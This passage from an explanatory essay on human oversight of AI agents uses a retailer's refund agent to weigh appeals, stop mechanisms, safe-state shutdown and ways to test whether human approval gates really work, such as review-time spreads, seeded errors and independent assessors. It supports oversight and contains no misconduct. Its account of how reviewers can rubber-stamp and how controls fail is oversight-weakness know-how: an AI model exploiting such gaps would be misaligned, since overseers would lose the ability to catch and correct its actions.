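Appeals put the burden on the person who has already suffered the harm, as Green points out, and many people don't know how to appeal or don't have the time. The refund reviewer wrongly refuses about 10 customers a day. If 5 percent of them appealed, the rate Cigna expected among its members, there would be one appeal every two days. Hardly any of the customers who were overpaid would contact the company. A company can't rely on appeals alone to find its errors, but they give some people a remedy that a reviewer behind the scenes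 can't provide.

### Approving and stopping

A person can also control an AI by stopping it, without having to approve each thing it does. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company has a central system that can stop all model output from a training job within 35 seconds of a single order to halt.

In the 35 seconds it takes to halt the refund agent, it would send about one more refund at its normal pace. With the fault imagined earlier, which sent ten refunds a second, it would send another 350, worth $14,000. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order to halt, and the ten minutes that staff took to notice that fault had already cost $240,000. An earlier alarm would therefore save far more money than a faster halt.

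Approving payments and stopping the agent protect against different failures. Approval can catch a single wrong refund, which the power to stop usually can't. But if the agent starts using the wrong price on every order, a reviewer who can only refuse payments one at a time will miss some, so it is better to stop the agent and fix it. The reviewer should therefore have both powers. If three refunds in a row have the same mistake, they should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager.

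Sterz and colleagues' four conditions also apply to stopping a system. Someone has to know that something is wrong, have a working stop button, and be willing to press it. Willingness may be the hardest part, because a halt delays every customer, whereas a refusal delays only one. Staff may also lack the knowledge they need, as at Knight Capital, where they couldn't tell what to switch off. Regular drills would help, as would a promise not to punish anyone for a false alarm.

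How the agent stops also matters. Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state", which an abrupt shutdown might not produce. If the refund agent stops after paying a customer but before recording the payment, it may pay the same customer again when it restarts.

### Evidence that an approval gate works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways a company could test whether its reviewers are in control, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a refuse button exists, but it can't show whether reviewers use it well.

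Hsu and colleagues propose that banks judge an approval gate by its logs. At one of their levels of autonomy, a person approves every material action. An agent would qualify for that level only if the logs showed that reviewers took time over their approvals and sometimes edited or rejected its proposals. If the logs showed approval by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help when it is unsure, regardless of its settings. That classification still seems generous, because such an agent depends on a person who responds properly when it asks.

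Each kind of evidence can mislead if a company looks at it alone. An average review time of 30 seconds could mean that the reviewer spent about 30 seconds on every refund, or that they clicked through 900 refunds in 2 seconds each and spent nearly five minutes on each of the other 100. The company should check the whole spread of times, especially for large refunds.

Refusal rates have a similar problem. The refund reviewer refuses 16 of the day's 1,000 refunds and catches 6 errors. Someone who refused 16 at random would have the same refusal rate and catch about one error a week. Edits are better evidence, because it is hard to change $40 to $25 without looking at the order. But a reviewer might correct prices carefully and never check which card the money goes to.

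Measuring how many errors reviewers catch gives the most direct evidence of control, and Hsu and colleagues suggest doing this with periodic seeded tests. The company should also measure false rejections.

The table shows what the retailer could collect for each of the conditions in this section:

| Condition | Evidence the retailer could hold |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Tests in which a refused refund never goes out, even if the agent submits it again |
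| Epistemic access | The share of past errors that the reviewer could have spotted from the screen |
| Self-control | Detection rates and review times for each hour of the shift |
| Fitting intentions | Reviewers' targets and bonuses, and what happened to those who refused most often |
| Tracking | Old cases rerun with one important fact changed |
| Tracing | The name of the manager who set the workload and has seen the test results |

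The retailer also has to decide in advance what result would be good enough, because none of the laws above sets a number. Suppose it will accept no more than 2 wrong refunds a day. If there are 10 errors a day and the reviewer checks every refund, the reviewer has to catch at least 80 percent of them. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could be as low as about 71 percent. The reviewer would have to catch about 88 for the retailer to be reasonably confident that the rate was above 80 percent, and even then only for the kinds of error it had planted.

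If the reviewer falls short, the company can improve the screen, shorten the queue or limit what the agent can do. It shouldn't keep telling customers that a person checks every refund, because they will assume that someone would notice a mistake.

It also matters who runs the tests. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between a company that describes its controls, one that tests them itself, and one that has an independent assessor test them. For refunds, the retailer's own tests are probably enough, since missed errors cost it money. When errors mostly harm other people, as a health insurer's wrongful denials do, an outside assessor should plant test errors and publish how many the reviewers caught.
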